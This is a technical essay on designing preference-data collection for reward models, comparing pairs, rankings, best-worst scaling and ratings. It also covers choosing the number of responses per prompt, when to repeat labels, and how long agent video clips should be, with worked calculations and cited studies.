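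Single words also carry almost no context. The participants had instructions to remember but nothing to read before each list, so the study provides little evidence about sharing the reading time of a long document. We can roughly estimate the effect by adding 120 seconds of reading to the fitted times. Without the added context, choosing from three words narrowly beats choosing from ten, at 0.44 bits per second against 0.42, measured by the ceilings, which here include the positive or negative label. With the extra 120 seconds, choosing from ten beats choosing from three by 62%. Context would also raise the best number of options for real responses, but by much less, because they take far longer to read than single words.

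Studies with richer material report time less precisely. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interface for comparing groups of agent behaviors. Expert users gave 86.7% more preferences with it than with pairs. Preferences from the same group provide overlapping information, so the gain in information was probably smaller.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, used an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, to rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by its progress on a task. In each of the three tasks, at least one of these list lengths trained the robot about as well as pairs did, or better. This is a lenient test because rankings had three chances to match pairs. No single length was best in all three tasks. Katkuri and colleagues had suspected this would happen, because a longer list contains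 more information but is also more likely to include images that are hard to tell apart. Although an AI judge doesn't tire, it can still fail to distinguish similar responses.

### Do people rank the lower places carelessly?

The case for ranking depends on labelers ordering the third and fourth responses as carefully as they pick the first. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also assumed this when they modeled a ranking as a series of choices with equal noise in each. If labelers take less care with the lower ranks, rankings of long lists, such as the four to nine responses ranked for InstructGPT, contain less information than they seem to.

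Economists have studied the question for decades, using surveys in which people rank products or policies. They analyze the answers with the rank-ordered logit model, which is Plackett-Luce with each score calculated from features of the option, such as its price. If people fill every place in the ranking with equal care, the estimated weight of each feature should be about the same from first choices alone as from whole rankings. Chapman and Staelin found in 1982 that the weights often changed. Hausman and Ruud observed in 1987 that they often shrank steadily as economists included lower ranks. Smaller weights mean smaller gaps between scores, as if people chose more randomly toward the bottom of the list. The usual explanation is that ranking many items is tiring and people know their favorites better than the rest.

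Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody is careless. They imagined people ranking three options with true scores of 2.22, 1.11 and 0. Every ranking followed from the scores plus random noise. The noise had the same distribution for every option, but that distribution differed slightly from the one the standard model assumes. The model estimated the top two scores at 2.21 and 1.27 from first choices, but at 1.85 and 0.88 from whole rankings. These drops of 17% and 31% came from assuming the wrong noise distribution.

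Shrinking scores are therefore weak evidence that people rank carelessly. Yan and Yoo don't show that people rank carefully, either, and a reward model trained on whole rankings could end up with compressed scores whether or not they do. A project can test its own labelers more directly by having a second person redo a sample of the rankings, then comparing how often the two agree on pairs near the top and on pairs near the bottom. The pairs compared should have similar score gaps, since agreement could otherwise be lower at the bottom because the weaker responses were more alike.

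In the worst case, everything below first place is random, and a ranking of four carries only the 0.63 bits of a best-of-four choice while taking 20 seconds longer. With the long post, it would still yield 16% more information per second than a pair, and if the lower ranks were as good as the model assumes, it would yield 2.6 times as much as a pair. With the one-line question, the ranking would yield 24% less than a pair at worst and 1.7 times as much at best. Asking for the full ranking is therefore low-risk when the context takes a long time to read. The designer can discard the lower ranks later if they turn out to be useless, but can't recover them from a best-of-four choice.

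Discarding them may mean changing the training method too. Zhu and colleagues found a theoretical advantage in fitting whole rankings, but according to Katkuri and colleagues, later work by Lee, Yi and Oh found that splitting rankings into pairs can perform better in practice and takes less computation. A project that has collected rankings can try both methods on the same data.

### Naming the best and the worst

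Best-worst scaling is a compromise between choosing and ranking. The labeler sees several items, usually four, and names the best and the worst. With four items, these two answers determine the order within five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

Asking for the best and worst of four responses allows 12 possible answers, so a query yields at most log2 12 = 3.58 bits. It takes four comparisons. The labeler compares A with B and C with D, then compares the two winners and the two losers. One more comparison, between the middle two, would complete the ranking. With the long post, a best-and-worst query takes 280 seconds. Its rate of 0.0128 bits per second is between the rates for the best-of-four choice and the full ranking.

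That last comparison is often the hardest, but it adds only 10 seconds. If the middle responses are one point apart, it provides about 0.16 bits, or 0.016 bits per second, more than three times the noisy ranking's average rate. At c = 120, it stops being worthwhile when the labeler gets it right less than about 63% of the time, or when a close call takes much longer than 10 seconds. Best-worst scaling makes most sense in those cases. With three responses, naming the best and the worst already gives the complete order.

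Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Online workers either rated each term from −4 (very negative) to 4 (very positive) or named the most positive and most negative of four terms. Both methods used the same total number of annotations, an average of 20 per term. To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split each set of annotations in half, calculated scores from each half and correlated the results.

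The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much larger for difficult phrases, such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. Best-worst scaling also reached a reliability of 0.95 with 30% of the annotations that ratings needed.

Annotations may take different amounts of time, though. A best-worst annotation requires reading four terms and giving two answers, while a rating requires reading one term and giving one answer. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the effort involved. On their figures, best-worst scaling saves time only if a question takes less than about 3.3 times as long as a rating. Word timings from Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suggest that it does, because choosing from four words and labeling the choice took about 1.5 times as long as labeling one word, and naming the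 worst as well should not double that.

The method is harder to apply to responses than to terms. Kiritchenko and Mohammad put each term into eight different groups of four and scored it by how often people called it the best minus how often they called it the worst. A response belongs to one context, and a project usually shows it with only one set of rivals, so this count would give it very few possible scores. A designer would have to turn each group's answers into five pairs and fit Bradley-Terry to the pairs, or adapt Plackett-Luce. The designer could also generate more responses and show them in overlapping groups, but a labeler would have to read the context again for each group, unless the same labeler did them all in one sitting.

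Reliability also varies with the material. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024) used best-worst scaling to judge how closely texts in African and Asian languages were related in meaning, and its split-half correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. Low agreement on individual questions can be harmless. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) points out that when people can't agree which of two similar items is more extreme, the items get similar scores, as they should. This applies to any comparison format that collects several answers, and it is a reason to judge a format by how well its final scores repeat.

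### When ratings and comparisons conflict

Ratings seem to offer the most information, but much of it only describes how the labeler uses the scale. Four ratings on a seven-point scale have 7^4 = 2,401 possible answers, so they can carry at most 11.2 bits. With the long post, rating all four responses together takes 280 seconds, so the rate would be at most 0.04 bits per second, two and a half times that of a ranking.

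Ziegler and colleagues started with ratings from 1 to 10 but gave them up. Two good labelers would often agree on the order of the responses but use different numbers, and the labelers' standards drifted as the system's responses changed. Careless workers could also pass the quality checks by giving typical scores when most scores were 7 or 8. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that even with single words, which don't change, workers who rated the same term twice gave a different score 37% of the time. The average change was 1.27 points on the nine-point scale.

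Ratings can also lead to different preferences than pairwise comparisons do. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), one group of 13 workers rated responses from 1 to 7 and another group of 13 compared the same responses in pairs, with four people judging each item. The preferences implied by the ratings differed from those given in the comparisons for 59% of 500 pairs.

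| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favor the same response | 27% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13% |
| Only one format gives a tie | 45% |
| The formats favor opposite responses | 14% |

Most of the conflicts involve a tie in one format. When both formats produced a winner, the winners still differed about a third of the time. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, because different workers used each format. Within the comparison format, a fourth worker matched the verdict of the other three only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only one side called a tie. The study therefore doesn't show how often one person would contradict themselves by switching formats.

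The format itself seems to affect which response people favor. In one case where workers explained their judgments, those comparing two responses preferred the denser one, while those rating it marked it down for not following the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its comparisons, used each to pick the best of 64 responses, and measured how often people preferred these picks to a reference model's answers. When people compared the answers directly, the picks based on comparisons improved on the original system by 11.2 percentage points, and the picks based on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the comparison-based picks lost their advantage, gaining about 4 points while the rating-based picks gained about 5. A project that collects preferences and evaluates models in the same format may therefore overestimate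 its progress.

Ratings can show whether a response is good enough, which no comparison can establish. Another way to find this out is to have the labeler rank the responses and then mark the last acceptable one, much as Martín-Urcelay and colleagues had people mark the last positive word. This adds one decision but no further reading.

### Matching the format to the material

The table below combines the calculations with the evidence on noise. A short context takes under 10 seconds to read, and a long one takes over two minutes. A short response takes about 10 seconds, and a long one takes a minute or more. The recommendations for long responses are more cautious than the formula, which favors showing four responses over a pair at almost any length. The formula assumes labelers read each response once, but they often reread even when there are only two, and four long responses give them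 much more to remember and reread. No experiment described here timed people ranking long responses to a long document, so a project with such material should test at least two formats in its pilot.

| Context | Responses | Labelers mostly agree | Labelers often disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | Ranking of three or four | Pairs, unless a pilot shows that lower ranks are reliable |
| Short | Long | Pairs | Pairs |
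| Long | Short | Ranking of four | Ranking or best-worst choice of four, with a check on the lower ranks |
| Long | Long | Ranking of three | Best of three, or pairs if labelers start to skim |

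## Deciding between more responses and more prompts

Every response a labeler reads for one prompt takes time that could go to another prompt. Take the 570-word post again, with c = 120 seconds, r = 30 and d = 10. A labeler has read it and compared two responses, and the designer can continue in any of these ways:

| Next step | Seconds | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same labeler a third response | 40 | Another comparison on the same post |
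| Show a new post of the same length with two responses | 190 | A first comparison on a new post |
| Give the same query to a second labeler | 190 | A second opinion on the same comparison |

The labeler could read and compare nearly five more responses to the old post in the time a new post takes, but those comparisons would give partly overlapping information.

### Why ten pairs are not ten facts

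When a labeler ranks five responses from A to E, the four neighboring pairs (A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E) determine the other six. Training a reward model on all ten pairs as separate examples therefore counts one ranking as ten independent judgments.

One solution is to drop pairs whose preferences can be inferred from the other pairs. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses. Each scientist's five hypotheses gave ten possible pairs, and the researchers kept only the four neighboring pairs to prevent overfitting.

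Keeping only neighboring pairs biases the data, because neighbors in a ranking are not a random sample of pairs. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1.4, 0.7 and 0. In the Plackett-Luce model, C beats A 20% of the time. But A and C are neighbors only when B comes first or last, and in those rankings C beats A 26% of the time. A reward model trained only on neighbors would therefore learn too small a gap between A and C. It is safer to keep all the pairs and give each of them less weight.

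Beyond their logical dependence, pairs from one ranking can share labeling errors, and they all come from the same prompt. In a ranking of five responses, each one appears in four pairs, so if a labeler misjudges one response, up to four pairs may be wrong. A labeler who misses that Comfortis works will tend to favor the flea summaries that get it wrong, and showing more summaries of that post will repeat the error. Even if the labeler reads the flea post perfectly, the comparisons teach the reward model little about what makes a good summary of a legal question.

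The within-context correlation, ρ, measures all this overlap with one number. Another comparison on the same post is worth as much as one on a new post when ρ is 0, and nothing when ρ is 1.

### A rule from survey sampling

Survey designers have a similar problem. In the Demographic and Health Surveys, interviewers ask people in developing countries about subjects such as contraception and child mortality. Before the interviews, a team has to travel to each selected area and list its households. Once the team is there, another interview is cheap, but it adds less information than an interview somewhere else because neighbors tend to resemble each other.

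*Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) uses a standard formula to choose the number of interviews per area. Across 48 surveys, the average correlation within an area was 0.06. When adding an area costs 20 to 25 times as much as one interview, the formula gives an optimum of 18 to 20 women per area.

In a preference collection, the context corresponds to the area and each comparison to an interview. The first response gives the labeler nothing to compare, so the time to read it belongs with the context. Each further response takes r seconds to read and d seconds to compare, and adds one comparison. The costs are therefore:

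f = c + r, the fixed time per context
g = r + d, the time for each extra response
m = K − 1, the number of extra responses

Suppose we want to estimate an average from the answers, such as how often labelers prefer one system to another. Let each answer have variance σ², and let any two answers about the same context have correlation ρ. The average of m answers about one context then has a variance of

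σ²·[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

This is the variance we would get from m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent answers. We can call that number the effective number of answers, and it can't exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, a thousand responses to one post are worth less than five independent comparisons.

More responses per context also mean fewer contexts. In a total labeling time of B seconds, labelers can cover B/(f + m·g) contexts, so the variance of the overall average is

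(σ²/B)·(f + m·g)·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on m. The term m·g·ρ grows with m, because extra responses repeat each other. The term f·(1 − ρ)/m shrinks, because more comparisons share the fixed time. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the rule:

m = √[(f/g)·(1 − ρ)/ρ], and K = m + 1

For the long post, f = 150 and g = 40. If ρ = 0.2, then m = √(3.75 × 4) ≈ 3.9 and the best K is about 5. For a one-line question with c = 5, f is 35 and the best K is about 3. If the answers overlap more, with ρ = 0.5, the best K for the long post also falls to about 3.

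The next table shows the effective number of answers a labeler gives per hour.

| K | c = 120, ρ = 0.2 | c = 120, ρ = 0.5 | c = 5, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 48.0 |
| 3 | 26.1 | 20.9 | 52.2 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 20.0 | 49.8 |
| 5 | 29.0 | 18.6 | 46.2 |
| 6 | 28.6 | 17.1 | 42.6 |
| 9 | 25.5 | 13.6 | 33.8 |

The exact choice of K hardly matters near the best value. With the long post and ρ = 0.2, anything from four to six responses is within 2% of the maximum. But using pairs in that case wastes about a third of the labelers' time, as does using nine responses with the one-line question. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Cluster Optimal Sample Size for Demographic and Health Surveys*, measure the loss by how much wider the confidence interval becomes. With the long post, using pairs widens it by 24%, while using four responses instead of five widens it by less than 1%.

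Two responses are better than three only if ρ is greater than f/(f + 2g), which is 0.65 for the long post and 0.30 for the one-line question.

### How far the rule applies to reward models

The rule is only approximate for a reward model, which learns much more than an average. The model can learn some things from almost any post, such as that contradicting the source is bad, and a few contexts with many responses may be enough for these. Other lessons come up only in certain kinds of prompts, and more summaries of a post about fleas won't teach them. A project that expects its reward model to meet unfamiliar topics should therefore choose a slightly lower K than the rule gives.

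The rule also assumes that each extra response takes one comparison, as in a best-of-K choice, but ranking a third or fourth response can take two. In that case g = r + 2d, and the best K for the long post falls from 4.9 to 4.5. The extra comparisons also provide information, so correcting the rule isn't worthwhile.

Researchers have derived similar rules for sampling from language models, which also have to process a prompt before they can respond. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, find the same square root when each prompt has its own cost. Without that cost, they find that it is best to draw one sample per prompt from as many prompts as possible. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different kind of estimate.

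Preference queries differ because a comparison needs at least two responses. Even if the context took no time to read, reading the first response would still take a fixed amount of time. With c = 0 and ρ = 0.2, the rule gives K = 2.7, so long contexts are not the only reason to use more than two responses.

The square-root rule depends on what the designer wants to minimize. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives the number of responses per prompt from a worst-case bound on error instead of a variance, and the best number then grows as the 2/3 power of the cost ratio. If the cost of a prompt rises eightfold relative to the cost of a response, the best number of responses rises fourfold, compared with 2.8 times under the square root. Under both rules, the number of responses increases with context length, but by a smaller factor than reading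 time does.

### Estimating the within-context correlation

The times in the rule come from the pilot, but ρ is harder to find. None of the preference studies described so far reports it. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured a related quantity: they had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer mathematics problems repeatedly and checked how often it repeated its usual answer. The correlation within a problem was 0.44 for grade-school problems and 0.48 for competition problems, so no number of samples from one problem was worth more than about two independent ones. The correlation for people's preferences could be quite different, but these figures are a reason not to assume a value as low as the 0.06 in household surveys.

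A project can make its own estimate from a pilot in which labelers rank several responses to each post. Aliaga and Ren use data from earlier surveys to calculate how much larger the variance is than it would be with independent answers. The same method works here if the project already has a rough reward model:

1. Have labelers rank five responses to each of 200 posts.
2. Choose four pairs per post without looking at the rankings, for example the first response shown against each of the others.
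3. Score each pair 1 if the reward model predicted the labeler's preference and 0 if it didn't.
4. Compare how much the average score varies between posts with how much it would vary if the four results were independent.

Suppose the reward model is right 70% of the time. A single result has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the average of four independent results would have a variance of 0.21/4 = 0.0525. If the actual variance between posts is 0.084, which is 1.6 times as large, then 1 + (4 − 1)ρ = 1.6 and ρ = 0.2.

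With 200 posts, the standard error of ρ is roughly 0.04. This is accurate enough, because the best K only falls from 5.4 to 4.4 as ρ rises from 0.16 to 0.24. At 350 seconds per ranking, the pilot takes about 19 hours. A project without a reward model could score whether labelers preferred the longer response, or the one from a particular system, but the result would describe only that feature.

This estimate shows whether the reward model's errors cluster by post, which is related to, but different from, how much another comparison would improve the model. A large project can measure the latter directly with its first batch. If labelers rank five responses to each of 2,000 posts, the designer can train one reward model on 1,000 complete rankings and another on a single pair from each of about 1,840 posts, which represents the same labeling time. The designer can then collect the rest of the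 data using the design whose reward model better predicts preferences on new posts.

### InstructGPT's rankings and Llama 2's pairs

The two best-known early collections made opposite choices. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses per prompt to collect comparisons faster. The reward model had about 33,000 training prompts, so the rankings would yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

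When all the pairs were first shuffled together as separate training examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Each response from a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so training updated the model on the same text up to eight times, much as if it had made several passes through the dataset.

Their solution was to process all the pairs from one prompt together and average their penalties:

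loss for one prompt = −[1 / (K(K−1)/2)] × the sum over all pairs of log P(preferred response beats the other)

P is the Bradley-Terry probability. Each update to the model now uses all of a ranking's pairs together. Ouyang and colleagues report that this stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out data. It also saved computation, because the reward model has to score each response only once. Treating the whole ranking as a single observation under Plackett-Luce also avoids counting it many times. Lambert notes that the reward models for the early Starling 7B and 34B language models used this approach.

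Averaging gives each prompt the same total weight, whether labelers ranked four responses or nine. This is right if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.2, a ranking of nine is worth 3.3 effective answers and a ranking of four is worth 2.1, so the longer ranking should count about 1.6 times as much. Counting every pair equally would give the longer ranking six times as much weight, a much larger error. A project that mixes values of K could weight each prompt by its effective number of answers.

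InstructGPT's K also looks high for many of its prompts. For one-line questions with 100-word responses, the rule gives a K of about three. Ouyang and colleagues don't report labeling times, and some of their tasks, such as summarization, required more reading. Still, they used rankings to collect more comparisons per hour, and that measure always overstates the value of a large K.

Meta did the reverse a year later. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that its team chose pairs over other formats mainly to maximize the diversity of prompts. Labelers wrote a prompt, then chose between two responses and said how much better their choice was. The team collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way, over 40 times the number of prompts InstructGPT had, although some comparisons may come from successive turns of the same conversation. The paper doesn't test pairs against rankings and leaves other formats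 to future work.

When labelers write the prompts, their writing time also counts. Llama 2's responses averaged 234 tokens, or roughly 175 words, which would take about 53 seconds to read at the pilot's speed. If writing a prompt takes a minute and a decision takes 10 seconds, f is 113 seconds and g is 63. Pairs are then best only if ρ is above 0.47. That is possible, but if ρ were 0.2, three or four responses per prompt would have been better. Meta's preference for diverse prompts makes most sense if prompts are quick to write or if the reward model has to cover a very wide range of requests.

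### Experiments on prompts against responses

*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested the choice directly. The researchers took prompts with two responses each from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and added two responses to each from other language models. They trained models on datasets with the same total number of responses: 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three or 12,000 with four. They repeated the experiment with an eighth of the data.

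One training method, supervised fine-tuning, used only the top response to each prompt. The other, called PRO, used the whole ranking. A separate reward model scored the results:

| Model and training method | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| OPT-1.3B, top response only | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
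| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, top response only | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

Using four responses per prompt also beat using two responses on twice as many prompts in every test with the smaller datasets. For OPT-1.3B with PRO, starting from 12,000 prompts with two responses each, doubling the prompts to 24,000 raised the score by 1.0 point, while doubling the responses to four per prompt raised it by 2.5 points.

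The budget counted responses but not reading time, which understates the advantage of more responses when contexts are long. In the example with c = 120, ranking four responses takes 290 seconds, while comparing two pairs on separate posts takes 380. With c = 5, ranking takes 175 seconds and the two pairs take 150, so some of the advantage would disappear.

Other features of the experiment favored more responses. The added responses came from different models, so they brought more variety than further samples from one model would have. Training on the top response of four also gives the model a better example to imitate than the top response of two, even if it learns nothing from the comparison. And a reward model produced the rankings, so no labeler could misread a prompt and make the same mistake about all its responses. The gain from adding responses could be considerably smaller for a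 reward model trained on human rankings.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the same choice for test sets, to find which ones best predict how much quality is lost when a system trains against an imperfect reward model. They built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels and treated each in turn as the true preferences. Then they measured how well the other models' test accuracy predicted the loss.

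With the number of prompts fixed, testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues also compared test sets that took the same total number of comparisons to label, using simulated noisy labelers who sorted the responses by comparing pairs. For best-of-N sampling, more responses per prompt still helped, but the benefit soon faded when the total number of comparisons was small. For reinforcement learning, more responses per prompt gave no significant advantage.

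This budget leaves out reading time too. Sorting four responses takes up to five comparisons, so the alternative is five pairs, each on a different prompt. At c = 120, the ranking takes 290 seconds and the five pairs take 950. Even at c = 5, the pairs take more than twice as long. If the budget were measured in hours, more responses per prompt would look better than they did in the study. However, these results are about choosing test data, and a dataset that distinguishes reward models well may not be the best one for training them.

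Experiments from 2025 mostly add responses without cutting prompts, so they show how quickly the benefits fade but not what more prompts would have achieved instead. In *DCRM* (2025), selecting training pairs from five responses per prompt raised a Llama 2 model's benchmark score from 12.6 to 22.4, and selecting from eight raised it to 23.4. The researchers suspect that one model can produce only so much variety. *HPS* (2025) compared 5, 20, 50 and 100 responses per prompt and found no real change in two measures of output quality, although two other measures of alignment improved.

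An extra response therefore helps most when it differs from those already shown. For Llama 2, the two responses in each pair came from different versions of the model and were sampled with varying randomness. The helpfulness reward model predicted the labelers' choice in 81% of pairs where they rated one response significantly better, but in only 55% of pairs where they rated it negligibly better or were unsure. If a project can produce only near-duplicates, it should move on to a new prompt sooner than the rule suggests.

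Labelers can also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons trained better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. But a labeler has to understand both contexts. With two long posts, one comparison would take 310 seconds instead of 190. In 310 seconds, the labeler could choose the best of five responses to a single post. People may also find it hard to say whether a summary about fleas is better than one about a wedding dress. The method is more promising for short prompts, where the second context adds only about five seconds.

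There is also a theoretical reason to show at least three responses some of the time. Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce don't account for correlated preferences, where someone who likes one response will probably like a similar one. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations, however many a project collects, while best-of-three choices can. The correlations matter if a system will use the reward model to assemble a varied set of responses, but they probably matter little for scoring one response at a time.

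### When to ask a second labeler

A second labeler has to read everything again, so repeating a query takes as much reading as labeling a pair on a new post of the same length. The repeat can correct a mistake or show that the choice was close, while a new pair gives the reward model a new situation to learn from.

Stiennon and colleagues measured how much repeated labeling helps when people compare summaries. A single labeler agreed with the researchers' own choices 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. The researchers still usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

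A rough calculation supports that decision. If the researchers' choices are always correct, a label that is right 72% of the time provides 0.14 bits of information, and a majority vote that is right 77% of the time provides 0.22. The vote therefore provides about 1.5 times as much information as a single label but takes three times as much labeling time.

The researchers weren't always correct, and agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Suppose that researchers and labelers are equally reliable and make independent mistakes. For two people to agree 72% of the time, each must be right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. On these assumptions, combining three labels into a majority vote makes them worth only about 1.8 single labels.

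Other evidence favors quantity. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence labels made the reward model worse, and leaving out the labelers who agreed least with others didn't help. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. A reward model seems to learn mostly what labelers have in common, so it can average out individual mistakes across prompts without several people judging each one.

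Repeated labels measure how close each choice was. Kaufmann and colleagues showed that using agreement among four labelers as a sign of preference strength can improve a reward model. But they compared two ways of using the same labels, so they didn't test whether four labels per query are better than one label each on four times as many queries.

Repetition is most useful for test data. If single labels are right 83% of the time, even a perfect reward model would score only 83% against them, but 92% against the majority vote of three labels. Projects also need some repeated queries to monitor their labelers. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, 10 to 20% of each labeler's queries came from a shared pool. Repetition can also make sense in training when contexts are scarce, such as when a project has only a few hundred transcripts of a rare kind of failure.

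When a majority of three is worth having, the project can ask a third labeler only if the first two disagree, because two matching answers already settle the vote. At an agreement rate of 72%, this takes an average of 2.28 labels per pair instead of three. For the long post, it cuts the time per pair from 570 seconds to 433 without changing any majority verdicts.

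## Choosing the length of clips from an environment

A written response has an end, but an agent that plays a game or controls a robot keeps acting for as long as the simulator runs. To collect preferences about its behavior, a designer has to cut recordings into clips, and the length of the clips determines how long viewers spend watching them. Even for a very short clip, viewers also need time to work out what is going on, such as which ship the agent controls or which way the robot should be moving.

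### Clips of one to two seconds

Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1 to 2 seconds in all their experiments. Robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 simulator steps depending on the task, and Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. Contractors could choose either clip, call a tie or click "can't tell", and the researchers left the "can't tell" pairs out of the data. Contractors answered the average query in 3 to 5 seconds, so the 700 answers for a robot task take 35 to 58 minutes.

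To find out what the clips contributed, the researchers replaced them with single frames on the robot tasks. The agents then learned much worse from the same number of answers, and matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. A program that knew the true reward gave the answers, so the test compared how much information each answer provided, not how long a person would take to give it. But people compared short clips nearly as fast as single frames.

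Longer clips helped significantly more per clip but significantly less per frame. When clips were very short, people took a while just to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew roughly linearly with clip length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this linear growth held. They don't give times for each length, so another project can use the same rule but has to find its own clip length.

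Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014) asked people to compare whole trajectories, meaning complete runs of the agent. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips instead, and collected about 100 times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Each comparison of whole trajectories must therefore have taken more than ten times as long as a comparison of clips. This doesn't prove that clips are better, because the earlier tasks were much simpler.

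### Why the best length is near the bend

Suppose a labeler compares two clips, each *L* seconds long. The labeler needs *a* seconds to get oriented and decide, plus *b* seconds of watching for each second of clip length. The value of *b* is about 1 if the clips play at the same time and 2 if the labeler watches one after the other.

A labeler who can get oriented while the clips play needs only the longer of the two times, a or b·L. The time per query is therefore constant until L = a/b and proportional to L after that. Up to that length, longer clips provide more information in the same time. Beyond it, doubling the length doubles the time but, with diminishing returns, less than doubles the information, so the information rate peaks at L = a/b. Returns must diminish eventually, because a choice between two clips can provide at most 1 bit.

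A labeler who has to get oriented separately needs T = a + b·L, and there is no bend. The best length now depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If information grows as the square root of L, the rate is proportional to

√L / (a + b·L)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a + b·L = 2b·L, so L = a/b again. In both cases, the best clip takes as long to watch as the labeler needs for everything else.

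With a = 4 and b = 2, the best length is 2 seconds. The table assumes square-root growth throughout and counts the information from a one-second clip as 1 unit.

| Clip length (seconds) | Units per query | Units per second of clip | Units per minute, orienting while watching | Units per minute, orienting separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
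| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 21.2 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 0.35 | 10.6 | 8.5 |

The second and third columns show the same pattern as in 2017, in which a longer clip is worth more in total but less per frame. A labeler who gets oriented while watching takes 4 seconds to judge a two-second clip, which is also consistent with the 2017 times.

In the last two columns, clips of half or twice the best length lose 29% of the information per minute if orientation overlaps with watching, but only 6% if it doesn't. Real labelers probably orient themselves partly while watching and partly separately.

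The square root is an assumption. If information instead grows as L to the power p, the best length with separate orientation is (a/b)·p/(1 − p). In the example, this length is 0.9 seconds for p = 0.3 and 4.7 seconds for p = 0.7. The bend doesn't depend on p, so the 2017 rule is safer when labelers can get oriented as they watch.

Clips should be longer in environments that are harder to understand. If a viewer needs 30 seconds to make sense of a simulated warehouse, a/b is 15 seconds, and a labeler shown two-second clips would spend nearly all of their time getting oriented. Yet the 2017 length is still used. In the human experiments for *CLARIFY* (2025), a method for training on ambiguous queries, labelers judged 1.5-second robot clips.

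### Clips too short to judge

People may learn almost nothing from a clip until it is long enough to show a recognizable event, even though square-root growth implies that a tiny clip provides some information. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent that Christiano and colleagues trained on human answers never got past the first level, and they suspect that short clips of this game confused people. When a program answered using the game's score instead, the agent eventually did about as well as one trained on the score itself. The clips evidently contained enough information, but people may not have been able to see it.

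In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight participants rated individual clips of two simulated robots. Reacher is an arm that has to touch a target, and its clips showed whole episodes of 50 steps. Hopper is a single leg that has to hop forward for up to 1,000 steps. People couldn't judge Hopper from 50 steps, so the researchers allowed up to 200, but no more, because much longer clips tend to make reward learning harder.

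Hopper clips also ended early when the robot fell, so a clip's length alone gave some indication of its quality. Christiano and colleagues had removed such early endings from their tasks because they wanted the agent to learn the goal only from people's answers.

The right number of steps for a clip differs between environments. Fifty steps cover a complete attempt in Reacher but are too few to judge by in Hopper, and 25 steps of an Atari game last 1.7 seconds. A designer should choose the clip's length in seconds, at the speed people will watch it, then convert that to steps.

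Clips can also end before the consequences of an action appear, as when a Breakout clip stops just as the ball heads past the paddle. The contractors in 2017 had instructions to judge only what they saw happen, which suits a reward model that adds up the rewards within the clip. But people may still consider where things are heading. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of two agents with the same average distance from a goal, one approaching it and the other moving away. A viewer would prefer the approaching one, although a sum of rewards based on distance might be the same for both.

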